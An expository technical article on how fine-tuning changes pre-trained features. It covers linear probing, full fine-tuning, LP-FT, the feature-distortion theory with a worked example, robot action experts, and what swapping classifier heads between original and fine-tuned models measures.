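# How fine-tuning changes pre-trained features, and what swapping classifier heads reveals about it

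## Backbones, heads and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on a large, varied dataset and training it further on a smaller set of examples from one task. It is a common way to turn a general-purpose model into a classifier of satellite photographs, traffic signs or customer enquiries. It also changes the network internally, and the network may lose abilities it had before. To locate the damage, researchers divide the classifier into a backbone and a head. The backbone turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers. The head, usually a single linear layer, turns that list into one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

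### From an image to a score

The backbone is a function f that takes an input x and produces a feature vector z = f(x). The head consists of a matrix W and a vector b, and it computes the scores Wz + b. W has one row per class. The score for class c is w_c · z + b_c, where w_c is the row for that class. This is the sum of the products of matching numbers in w_c and z, plus a constant b_c. The vectors that a backbone produces make up its feature space, and each row of W is a direction in that space. Images whose vectors point along w_c score highly for class c. The boundary between any two classes is flat because it consists of the points where their linear scores are equal, so a head can only separate classes that the backbone has already placed on different sides of a flat boundary.

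CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model from OpenAI, is a frequent test case. Its image side is a Vision Transformer, the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model cuts a picture into square patches 32 pixels wide and passes them through 12 layers, together with one extra learned vector called the class token. The token's final state, a list of 768 numbers, represents the whole image. A head for EuroSAT, a satellite-image dataset with 10 classes, therefore has 10 rows of 768 numbers plus 10 constants, or 7,690 numbers. For SUN397, which has 397 kinds of scene, the total is 305,293. The backbone has about 86 million weights, so even the larger head is less than half a percent of the network.

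The word "feature" has a second meaning. Researchers who study the inner mechanisms of networks often reserve it for a meaningful pattern, such as "yellow" or "curved", which the network represents as a direction in feature space rather than as one of the 768 coordinates.

### Pre-training, linear probing and full fine-tuning

Pre-training is the large first stage of learning. Its data may be labelled photographs, such as the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, or images described more loosely by text. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Users of such a model mostly want its backbone.

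The head that comes with the model is normally of little use for a new task because its rows correspond to the pre-training classes. An ImageNet head has 1,000 rows, for things like acoustic guitars and school buses, but none for "impoverished settlement", a category in one well-known satellite dataset. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) notes that the last layers are specific to a dataset and have to be retrained for a new one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the pre-trained head with a single linear layer filled with zeros, with one output per new class. The other usual starting point is small random numbers. Either way, the new head initially contains no information about the task, and with zeros it gives every class the same score for every image. Replacing the head is still common, and *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026)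 notes that deployed vision transformers rarely keep their original one.

The two standard ways to train from there are linear probing and full fine-tuning. Linear probing freezes the backbone f and trains only the head's parameters, W and b. Full fine-tuning trains W, b and all the weights in f, with the head starting untrained and the backbone starting from its pre-trained weights. Both methods typically minimise the average cross-entropy loss. The formula p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k) converts the scores to probabilities, where s_c is the score of class c, and the loss for one example is −log p_y, where y is the correct class.

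Full fine-tuning, which also changes the backbone, is often more accurate than a linear probe. O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025) compared the two methods on several datasets in *Task Matrices*. On Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request, the language model RoBERTa-large reached 64.3% accuracy with a linear probe and 92.0% with full fine-tuning. For handwritten digits with CLIP ViT-B/32, the gap was small (98.7% against 99.4%), presumably because the original features already separated the digits almost perfectly.

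A linear probe also measures the quality of pre-trained features. It trains only a linear classifier on a frozen backbone, so its accuracy reflects what a linear classifier can already read from the features. Radford and colleagues evaluated CLIP mainly with linear classifiers because full fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset, which can hide a failure of pre-training to produce good ones.

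The original model has no head for the new task. To compare it with the fine-tuned model on that task, one must first supply a head, either by linear probing or, in CLIP's case, by building it from text.

### A head made from class names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which were trained together on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each training step raised the similarity between each image's vector and the vector of its own text, and lowered the image's similarity to the other texts in the batch. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

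This makes it possible to build a "zero-shot" classifier, which needs no labelled examples. The user writes a short sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and runs it through the text encoder. The resulting vector, scaled to length one, becomes the row of W for that class, and there is no constant b. The score of an image for "dog" is then the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence, times a fixed number. A sentence helps because a bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one class for construction cranes and another for the bird. Radford and colleagues averaged over 80 phrasings per class for ImageNet. Together, the sentences and the averaging raised accuracy by almost five percentage points over bare class names. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. A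 linear classifier trained with those labels on the same model's features reached 85.4%.

CLIP ViT-B/32 compares images and text in a shared space of 512 numbers, so each row of the zero-shot head has 512 entries, while the image vector z has 768. A learned matrix P maps z into the shared space. If t_c is the text vector for class c, then t_c · (Pz) equals (Pᵀt_c) · z, so P can be folded into the head by using Pᵀt_c as an ordinary row of 768 numbers. CLIP also rescales each image vector to length one, but this divides all of an image's scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which class scores highest. The zero-shot head can therefore be treated as an ordinary linear head. Experimenters still have to decide whether P belongs to the backbone or the head, and studies that decide differently measure slightly different features.

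Because this head exists before fine-tuning, it can also stay fixed throughout. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) froze the text encoder and the zero-shot head and trained only the image encoder for nine image-classification tasks. The original and fine-tuned backbones therefore share one head, so any difference in accuracy comes only from the image encoder.

### Forgetting and unfamiliar data

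Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks or classes caused by training on something new. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, trace the term to McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990). They give the example of someone who learns Italian after Spanish. The two languages share much of their grammar, so the learner ought to attach the new words to existing concepts. But learning Italian might damage the concept of verb conjugation, or leave the concept intact but break its link to the Spanish word "eres". The learner's Spanish would get worse in both cases, so a Spanish test could not show which had happened.

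Fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when the kind of task stays the same. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took classifiers that recognised a full set of classes and fine-tuned them on images from only some of those classes, usually in a new visual style. In one example, accuracy on the fine-tuning classes rose by roughly 60 percentage points, while accuracy on the classes left out fell from about 23% to about 3%.

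A fine-tuned model may also do badly on its own task when the inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the fine-tuning data. Inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data are in-distribution. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues tested several such differences in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They trained models on sketches and tested them on photographs of the same kinds of objects, or trained them to recognize bears from images of black bears and sloth bears and tested them on polar bears. Other models learned to classify land use from satellite images of North America and were tested on images of Africa and Europe.

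Accuracy can fall out of distribution simply because the new data are harder, so a fall alone doesn't show that fine-tuning did harm. A linear probe provides a baseline because it leaves the pre-trained features unchanged. When Kumar and colleagues fully fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, it scored 97.3% on new CIFAR-10 images and 82.4% on STL, a different collection with nearly the same categories. The probe scored 91.8% and 85.1%. Much of the fall would therefore have happened without full fine-tuning, but the fully fine-tuned network went from leading the probe by more than five points to trailing it by nearly three. Kumar and colleagues attribute such reversals to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes features in the directions its data cover and not in others.

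Both kinds of loss concern general features, which are useful for many tasks, including tasks the fine-tuning data do not cover. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) defined features learned on task A as general to the extent that they are useful for another task B. To measure this, they split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, trained a network on one half, froze its lower layers and trained new upper layers on the other half. Generality in this sense depends on which tasks are tested and how similar A and B are. The evidence that CLIP's features are general also comes from testing them on other tasks. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's features beat those trained on the best ImageNet model's features on 21 of 27 datasets.

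### Three explanations for one failure

When a fine-tuned model fails at something the original could do, Mai and colleagues ask whether the ability is "forgotten" or "buried". A toy example with two-dimensional features separates the possibilities further. Before fine-tuning, the backbone maps cats to (1, 0), dogs to (0, 1) and lorries to (−1, −1). The head's weights are (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, and the lorry score is always 0, so the model labels every image correctly. Suppose the model is then fine-tuned on lorries alone and stops recognising cats and dogs.

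Fine-tuning may remove features that the pre-trained backbone had. If the fine-tuned backbone maps cats and dogs to the same point, no head can tell them apart.

Fine-tuning may have moved the features while leaving the classes as distinct as before. Suppose cats used to land on (1, 0) and dogs on (0, 1), and the two have switched places. The original head now gets every cat and dog wrong, but a head with those two rows swapped gets them all right.

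The features may instead be intact and the head wrong. Suppose the features for cats and dogs haven't changed, but fine-tuning has added a constant 5 to the lorry score. A cat then scores 1 for "cat" and 5 for "lorry", so the model labels it a lorry. Swapping the original head onto the fine-tuned backbone restores the right answers.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lost from moved features by their directions. A feature's direction can shrink towards nothing or turn until it overlaps with another feature's, and later layers cannot undo the resulting loss of clarity. If the direction turns but stays distinct from the others, only the readout is misaligned, and realigning it recovers the performance. In a real example of a misreading head, Mai and colleagues traced the collapse on classes absent from fine-tuning chiefly to scores biased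 towards the fine-tuning classes.

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, as an example from language models shows. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a transformer two sets of invented biographies and then fine-tuned it only on new ones. Recall of one of the old sets collapsed and later partly returned, although the model never saw those facts again. A test at the low point would have suggested that the facts were gone.

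In real networks, the explanations can hold at the same time, with some features lost, others displaced and the head biased. Whether a feature counts as "gone" also depends on the predictor used to look for it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found that more flexible predictors could still detect traces of a feature that no longer showed in a small network's output. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, take the practical view that when a standard linear head can no longer recover information, the effect on the classifier is the same as forgetting.

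## Why fine-tuning changes the features

Full fine-tuning and linear probing start from the same features, so when the fine-tuned network does worse on unfamiliar data, the cause must be how training changed the features and the head. The head affects how the features change from the first step, because the training error is backpropagated to the backbone only through the head.

### How the error reaches the backbone

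Training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and it computes these directions backwards, from the output to the input. For one image, let p be the list of the model's class probabilities, and let e_y be a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the cross-entropy loss, the error at the output is e_y − p. The head's weight matrix W turns this error into a direction in feature space, Wᵀ(e_y − p), which is the sum of W's rows, each multiplied by the error for its class. The loss falls fastest if the feature vector z moves in this direction.

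Suppose there are three classes, and the model gives a photograph of a cat a probability of one third for each. The errors are 2/3 for "cat" and −1/3 for both "dog" and "lorry", so the backbone's weights change in a way that pushes z along ⅔w_cat − ⅓w_dog − ⅓w_lorry. In a trained head, w_cat points towards features that cats share, and the push strengthens them. In a random head, the rows point in arbitrary directions, so the push does too. The head improves during training, but by then the early steps have already changed the backbone. If the head starts at zero, the backbone receives no gradient in the first step, so only the head changes. The backbone starts to change in the second step. Some experimenters freeze a random head throughout fine-tuning, so only the backbone adapts.

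Fine-tuning pushes the features more strongly when the errors are larger and when the rows of the head's weight matrix have larger norms. Because all images share the backbone's weights, an update for one image also changes the features of others.

### Directions that training never touches

Kumar and colleagues worked out how far this spreading goes in a very simple network, whose backbone and head are both linear. The backbone is a matrix B that turns an input x of d numbers into k features, Bx. The head is a list v of k numbers, and the output is the single number v · Bx, which should match a target y. For the squared error (v · Bx − y)² on one example, the gradient with respect to B is

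2 (v · Bx − y) v xᵀ

The gradient for one training input x is the product of the error, the head and xᵀ, so each of its rows is a multiple of x. If an input u is orthogonal to x, then xᵀu = 0, and the gradient step leaves its features Bu unchanged. With many training inputs, the gradient is a sum of such matrices, so the features of any input orthogonal to every training input stay fixed however long training lasts.

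The head has no such restriction, since the same v applies to every input. Fine-tuning fits v to the altered features of the training inputs, but the model also applies v to the unaltered features of all other inputs. This mismatch is how feature distortion causes errors on unfamiliar data.

### A worked example

A case with two input numbers and one feature, like the one Kumar and colleagues draw, is small enough to solve by hand. Let the true answer for an input (x₁, x₂) be x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are (1, 1). The original backbone is B = (0.707, 0.707), which points in the same direction as the true weights and differs only in scale. The only training input is (1, 0), with target 1.

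Linear probing keeps B fixed and fits the head so that v × 0.707 = 1, which gives v = 1.414. The combined weights vB are then (1, 1), and the model is right for every input, including inputs that weren't in the training data.

Fine-tuning starts with the head v at 0 and changes both v and the backbone B. The second input number is 0 in the training data, so B₂ stays at 0.707. If the steps are very small, v changes at the rate −2(vB₁ − 1)B₁, and B₁ changes at the rate −2(vB₁ − 1)v. This means v² and B₁² grow at the same rate, so v² − B₁² stays at its starting value of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Training stops when the model fits its one example, at vB₁ = 1. Substituting B₁ = 1/v into v² − B₁² = −0.5 gives v⁴ + 0.5v² − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is v = 0.884. The backbone ends at B = (1.132, 0.707).

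The fine-tuned model fits (1, 0) exactly, but for (0, 1) it predicts 0.884 × 0.707 = 0.625 instead of 1. Stopping earlier would not help, because the prediction for (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.625 as the head grows from 0 to 0.884. No new head can fit both inputs with this backbone, because (1, 0) now requires a head of 0.884 and (0, 1) still requires 1.414.

The same equations give the outcome for other starting heads:

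| Starting head | Starting error on (1, 0) | Final head | Final B₁ | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.884 | 1.132 | 0.625 |
| 0.707 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.707 |
| 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 | 0.707 | 1.000 |
| 3 | −1.12 | 2.935 | 0.341 | 2.076 |

If the head starts at the probe's value, there is no error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Starting at half that value causes less distortion than starting at zero. If the head starts too large, fine-tuning shrinks B₁ instead of stretching it, and the prediction for (0, 1) is more than twice the correct value.

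### What the theorem assumes

The general theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers networks with many features and many training examples, but it needs several assumptions. The original features must be good, meaning that some ideal backbone and head give the right answer everywhere and pre-training has come within a small distance ε of that backbone, apart from a rotation. The shift must be large, meaning that the unfamiliar data extend into directions the training inputs do not span. The network must also have more parameters than the data can determine. Formally, the training inputs span m directions, where m is smaller than d − k, the number of input dimensions minus the number of features. Kumar and colleagues give the example of 10,000 input dimensions, 5,000 spanned directions and 100 features. Finally, the head must start at zero or at random, and training must take vanishingly small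 steps.

Under these conditions, the error of fine-tuning on unfamiliar data has a floor at every moment of training:

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

L is the mean squared error on the unfamiliar data, and σ measures how far those data extend in their narrowest direction. The angle θ compares the directions the original backbone responds to with the directions that training leaves unchanged. The vector w holds the true weights. φ measures how badly the starting head v₀ matches the ideal head v*, through φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|. In the worked example, φ is 2 and θ is 45 degrees. With ε = 0, σ = 1 and a third, irrelevant input number added to satisfy the condition on m, the lower bound is 0.24. The actual error is 0.375, so the bound is loose but still well above zero.

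The proof generalises the conserved quantity v² − B₁². Features outside the span of the training data never change, so the head can predict correctly from them only if it gets close to v*. A random or zero head starts far from v*, and it cannot move that far without the backbone changing by a corresponding amount. Once the backbone has changed, v* no longer gives correct predictions on the training inputs, so the model is wrong either on those inputs or on inputs outside their span.

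The lower bound on the error falls as ε grows, so the theorem guarantees nothing when the original features are poor. It also guarantees errors only in some directions outside the training data, although Kumar and colleagues conjecture that they occur in all of them. Nor does it rule out fine-tuning being the better method on data similar to the training data. If the original features are slightly wrong, fine-tuning can adjust them until a head fits the training data exactly, which no head on the frozen backbone can do.

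### The test on ten datasets

Real backbones are not linear, so Kumar and colleagues checked the predictions on ten shifts between training and test data. They used CLIP ViT-B/16 for the four ImageNet shifts and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, for the rest. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing in-distribution (85% against 83%) but less accurate out-of-distribution (59% against 66%). They also tested LP-FT, which trains the head first and then all the weights.

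| Accuracy (%) | In-distribution average | Out-of-distribution average | DomainNet | STL | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 82.4 | 92.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 85.1 | 82.7 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 90.7 | 93.5 |

Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, but three of them account for most of the difference. Probing led by 24 points on DomainNet, where the shift is from sketches to photographs and other kinds of picture. It led by about 18 on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them. On the other five, its lead was between 2.5 and 6 points. DomainNet is also unusual because probing won there in-distribution, by 89.4% to 84.5%, perhaps because the training set has only about 20,000 images.

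The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators tried to copy the original datasets as closely as possible. Because the shift is so small, the test images lie in directions that the training images cover, and fine-tuning has improved the features in those directions. On CIFAR-10.1, fine-tuning beat probing by almost ten points.

The effect also disappeared when the original features were weak. For Living-17, a task with 17 kinds of animal, Kumar and colleagues swapped the pre-trained network for an earlier version that was ten points less accurate on ImageNet. With this weaker network, fine-tuning scored 71% out-of-distribution and probing scored 66%. With the better network, fine-tuning had scored 78% and probing 82%.

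Early stopping did not close the gap, as the theorem predicts. Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using the out-of-distribution test data, which no practitioner could do, and fine-tuning still averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for probing.

The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction and well outside the measurement error. But the linear model predicts that the features of sufficiently unfamiliar inputs don't move at all, and here they moved about 89% as far as the others. The out-of-distribution images resemble the in-distribution ones, as a brown bear resembles a black bear, and a deep network has no clean division between directions that training changes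 and directions it doesn't. The linear model's mechanism could produce the accuracy gap, and these distances are consistent with it, but they do not show that it accounts for all seven points.

### Training the head first

If a bad starting head causes the damage, a good one should prevent it. LP-FT first trains a linear probe to get a head that suits the original features, then fine-tunes the whole model. Others had used this order as a rule of thumb, but Kumar and colleagues gave a reason for it and tested it on unfamiliar data. It averaged 68.9% accuracy there, almost ten points above ordinary fine-tuning and nearly three above probing. It also kept fine-tuning's advantage on in-distribution data, with one clear exception. On satellite images from North America, it reached 51.8%, between probing at 49.1% and fine-tuning at 56.5%. The original features may have been too poor for that task,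 in which case preserving them would reduce accuracy.

On Living-17, LP-FT moved the features by about 0.001, roughly 17 to 19 times less than fine-tuning did. LP-FT still beat probing alone on most datasets, so even this small movement helped. Its extra step, training a head on a frozen backbone, takes little computation, and Kumar and colleagues held total computation equal in the ImageNet runs. Other remedies limit the change directly, by penalizing movement or by averaging the original and fine-tuned weights.

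Less has been proved about LP-FT than about how fine-tuning damages features. Kumar and colleagues proved that LP-FT has no error on unfamiliar data if the original features are perfect. But in that case probing alone would also have no error, and the second stage would have nothing to improve, as in the third row of the first table. For imperfect features, which are the reason to fine-tune, they could not prove an upper limit on LP-FT's error.

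### How much change is useful

*How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) starts from the gap between the probe's predictions and the labels. If the probe reaches 100% accuracy on the training data with high confidence, almost no error remains to change the features during fine-tuning, so they stay nearly the same. That is ideal only if the features already suited the new task.

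Their analysis splits one small step of gradient descent into factors. The change in the features of image j is approximately

Δz_j = (γ/N) Σ_n K(j, n) · Wᵀ · (e_{y_n} − p_n)

where γ is the learning rate and N is the number of training images. K(j, n) is a matrix that describes how strongly a step taken for image n carries over to image j. The head supplies the direction, through Wᵀ. Ren and colleagues call the last factor, the remaining error, the "energy". They showed that the average distance the features travel during fine-tuning is at most a constant times the average length of e_y − p at the start. The bound is loose, and it relies on K changing slowly.

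The energy can vary widely. With ten classes and a head whose weights are all zero, every class gets a probability of 0.1 and the error vector has a length of 0.95. If a trained head gives the correct class 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, the length is about 0.01. The experimenter can set the energy anywhere between these values by choosing how long to train the head before unfreezing the backbone.

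Ren and colleagues distinguish "tiny", "mild" and "strong" adaptation. Adaptation is tiny after long head training, when the features hardly move. It is mild after moderate head training, when the feature vectors become longer but keep roughly their original direction, and classes that used to overlap move apart. It is strong with little or no head training. The energy is then high, and the head also keeps changing direction in the early steps, so the features are pushed in inconsistent directions and end up pointing in a different direction from the one they started in.

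In a small experiment, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a digit-recognition network seven times, each after a different length of head training, and then tested all 49 combinations of the resulting heads and backbones. Backbones that had adapted strongly worked badly with heads from other runs, but heads were almost interchangeable among the mildly adapted backbones.

On real tasks, the best amount of head training was usually between zero and the maximum. A network pre-trained on ImageNet without labels and moved to a flower-recognition task reached 77.0% accuracy with no head training, 84.9% with 200 passes through the data, and 86.8% with the number of passes that did best on separate validation images. For a network pre-trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include no flowers, the figures were 60.7%, 44.0% and 63.7%. Long head training lowered accuracy by almost 17 points compared with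 none because it held the backbone to features that barely separated the flowers. The head reached only 7% on its training data. For a network pre-trained on ImageNet with labels and moved to STL, the three figures were within 0.4 points of each other.

The direction of the energy matters as well as the amount. Label smoothing can keep some energy in reserve by training the head towards a target of roughly 0.9 for the correct class and spreading the rest over the others. Ordinary labels in the second stage then leave a small error that pushes each class further in its own direction. On STL this raised the cosine distance between old and new features from 0.017 to 0.055, and accuracy rose from 97.6% to 97.9%. Using ordinary labels first and smoothed ones second increased the distance to 0.085 but lowered accuracy to 97.0%. In that order, the error pushed against the separation between classes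 that the head had just learned.

These results qualify the case for LP-FT but don't overturn it. The accuracies are for new images from the fine-tuning dataset, whereas Kumar and colleagues were mainly concerned with data that differ from it. A little more feature change can improve accuracy on images like those in the fine-tuning dataset and still reduce it on other data.

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), argues that training the head to convergence lets the features adapt too little, especially when the old and new tasks differ a lot. In one example, a ResNet-18 moving from ImageNet to STL performed best when the backbone was unfrozen once the head had reached roughly 85% training accuracy. The thesis gives no way to know the best stopping point in advance. Measuring how far two tasks differ, and so how much energy to leave for adaptation, remains an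 open problem. Ren recommends trying several lengths of head training and comparing them on validation data.

### The size of the head

A trained head's remaining error affects the second stage, and Tomihari and Sato (2024) found in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* that the size of its weights does too. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. It comes from treating the network as a linear function of its weights near their current values, which makes the effect of a step easy to calculate.

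Let V be the head's matrix at the start of fine-tuning, and let δ be the error e_y − p for a training example. In this approximation, the change in features is proportional to Vᵀδ, and the resulting change in scores is proportional to VVᵀδ. Doubling the head therefore doubles the feature change from a step but quadruples the resulting change in scores. With the doubled head, the features need to move only half as far to produce a given change in scores through the backbone.

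Linear probing produces heads with large weights. Once a classifier gets most examples right, increasing the head's weights can lower the cross-entropy loss by scaling up all the scores, which makes the correct answers more confident. Full fine-tuning can also adapt the features until the loss is close to zero, after which larger weights barely lower it further. Linear probing trains only the head, which can rarely separate the classes perfectly, so its weights keep growing.

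Tomihari and Sato measured this in RoBERTa-base. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the head's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) was 0.78 both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, but 31.0 after probing and still 31.0 at the end of LP-FT. The features moved a distance of 21.6 in ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7 in LP-FT. On CB, a small dataset for a similar task, the distances were 22.1 and 12.0.

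These comparisons change several things at once, since a probed head is both larger and more accurate than a random one, and LP-FT normally uses a lower learning rate in its second stage. To isolate the effect of size, Tomihari and Sato multiplied the starting head by different factors before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. LP-FT still changed the features less than ordinary fine-tuning with a head of the same size, so size is not the only cause.

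Large heads make the model overconfident. On RTE, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy averaged 21 to 22 percentage points for both LP-FT and ordinary fine-tuning, but the worst gap was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing all scores by a constant chosen on validation data reduced the worst gap for LP-FT to 14 points without changing any prediction.

The calculation assumes that fine-tuning is a single pass during which the network stays close to its linear approximation. Features that move by 20 units have probably moved too far for that approximation to be accurate, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

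### New action modules on robot models

The same problem has recently appeared in robotics, on a much larger scale. A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and spoken or written instructions. Its builders usually start with a pre-trained vision-language model as the backbone and attach an "action expert", a smaller network that turns the backbone's internal states into continuous movements. The action expert is far more complicated than a linear head, but it also starts with random weights, and training propagates its errors back into the backbone.

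Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that letting the gradient from the action expert flow into the backbone made robots worse at following instructions. One such robot was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead. The researchers' remedy blocks this gradient. The backbone still learns about movement because it is trained at the same time to predict the robot's actions as discrete symbols, much as it predicts words. With these measures, the robots followed instructions better. On a table-clearing task, the model without them needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance.

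Freezing the entire backbone, as in linear probing, gave a success rate of 0%. Vision-language models have seen little robot data, and their original features lack what precise control requires. Kumar and colleagues also found that preserving features was the wrong choice when those features were weak.

*Wiring Matters* (2026) reports similar damage from an extra head that predicts affordances, the actions an object allows. The robot model averaged 96.2% with the head's gradient blocked from the backbone. With the gradient let through, it averaged 85.5%, 7.6 points below the same model with no extra head. The robot could still recognise and reach a unique object every time, but it lost accuracy when it had to use the instruction to choose between objects. By late 2026, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) listed damage from untrained action experts as a known risk.

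A direct test has since complicated this advice. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, pointed out that Driess and colleagues had always combined the blocked gradient with action symbols, so the effect of blocking alone was unknown. They trained models with and without each. In a driving simulator, letting the gradient through raised the share of the route the car completed from 60% to 70% when the backbone also learned action symbols, and from 43% to 60% when it did not. Simulated robot arms also improved. In one model family trained without action symbols, task progress rose from 10% to 33%.

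All these backbones kept training on general image-and-text data, which protects older abilities whether or not the gradient is blocked. Driess and colleagues had found that such data could restore instruction-following without any blocking. Hancock and colleagues scored driving, manipulation and the quality of the model's written driving explanations. They did not test how much general knowledge the backbone retained, and a backbone can lose some of that knowledge even as its driving improves.

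One of their training schedules closely resembles LP-FT: it trains the action expert for 100,000 steps on a frozen backbone, then trains both together for 200,000. With the gradient flowing, this gave 60% route completion without action symbols, the same as training everything together from the start. With action symbols it gave 63%, compared with 70% for joint training. Training the action expert first did not improve driving, though each figure comes from a single training run, and the backbone had 100,000 fewer steps to adapt than in joint training.

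## What a head swap measures

A head swap joins the classifier head of one model to the backbone of another and measures accuracy without any further training. Ren and colleagues swapped heads between fine-tuning runs, testing 49 combinations of digit-recognition heads and backbones. The same operation works between an original model and its fine-tuned version. A fall in accuracy means only that the head no longer suits the features it receives. It doesn't necessarily mean that the features have lost information, and features can also change without lowering accuracy.

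### The four pairings

Let f₀ be the original backbone, with head W₀ and b₀, and let f₁ be the fine-tuned backbone, with head W₁ and b₁. Two backbones and two heads make four classifiers:

| Head | Backbone | Test data | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original task | Performance before fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuning task | Performance after fine-tuning |
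| Fine-tuned | Original | Fine-tuning task | How far the new classifier depends on changed features |
| Original | Fine-tuned | Original task | Whether the old classifier still works |

Testing the fine-tuned head on the original backbone requires only labelled test images from the fine-tuning task, which the experimenter usually already has. If this pairing scores almost as well as the fine-tuned model, the head hardly depends on the changes to the backbone. If it scores at chance, the head works only with the changed features. This test cannot detect forgetting, because the original backbone still has all its original features.

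Putting the original head on the fine-tuned backbone tests for forgetting. The test requires labelled data and a head for the original task, and both can be hard to get. RoBERTa learned from unlabelled text, so it has no original classifier to put back. For CLIP, the experimenter can build a head from class names. The experimenter can also train a linear probe for the new task on the original backbone and use it as the original head. This requires only data from the new task, and the swap then measures whether the probe still works after fine-tuning.

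If the head stays fixed during fine-tuning, as CLIP's text-based head often does, putting the fine-tuned model's head on the original backbone gives the original model.

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across tasks. An accuracy of 55% is well above chance with ten classes but barely above it with two. A rescaled score corrects for this:

R = (A_swap − A_chance) / (A_own − A_chance)

A_own is the accuracy of the same head on its own backbone. R is 1 if the swap doesn't change accuracy and 0 if the swapped model does no better than chance. If A_own is 95%, a swapped accuracy of 55% gives R = 0.53 with ten equally common classes and R = 0.11 with two. When some classes are much more common than others, a model that always predicts the most common class can score well above 1/C, where C is the number of classes. Averaging the per-class accuracies avoids this, since a model that always predicts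 the same class then scores exactly 1/C. R is unreliable when A_own is close to chance, because its denominator is small.

### The directions a head responds to

Let Δ(x) = f₁(x) − f₀(x) be the change in an image's features. The scores of the fine-tuned head on the original backbone are

W₁f₀(x) + b₁ = [W₁f₁(x) + b₁] − W₁Δ(x)

The bracket contains the fine-tuned model's own scores, so the swap changes them by exactly W₁Δ(x). Any part of Δ(x) orthogonal to every row of W₁ has no effect.

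Even fewer directions can affect the predicted class. Adding the same amount to every score leaves that class unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. For classes c and k, the swap changes the difference by (w_c − w_k) · Δ(x). With C classes, every vector w_c − w_k is a linear combination of C − 1 of them, such as those that compare the last class with each of the others. The predictions of a ten-class head on 768 features therefore depend on at most 9 directions, and fine-tuning could change the features in the other 759 by any amount without affecting any prediction. The limit is 396 directions for SUN397's 397 classes, while a 1,000-class ImageNet head can use all 768.

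Putting the original head on the fine-tuned backbone changes the original model's scores by W₀Δ(x), where Δ(x) is the change in the features of image x. The reverse swap, which puts the fine-tuned head on the original backbone, uses a head with different weight rows and is usually tested on different images, so the two swaps can give very different results for the same pair of backbones.

In *EFC++*, Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2025) observed the limit of C − 1 in a network that learned the classes of CIFAR-100 a few at a time. They computed a matrix E from the gradients of the log-probabilities with respect to the features. For a small feature change δ, δᵀEδ indicates how much the predicted probabilities change. E was nonzero in as many directions as the number of classes seen so far, minus one. Random noise along those directions damaged the predictions, while noise along the others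 had no effect on accuracy.

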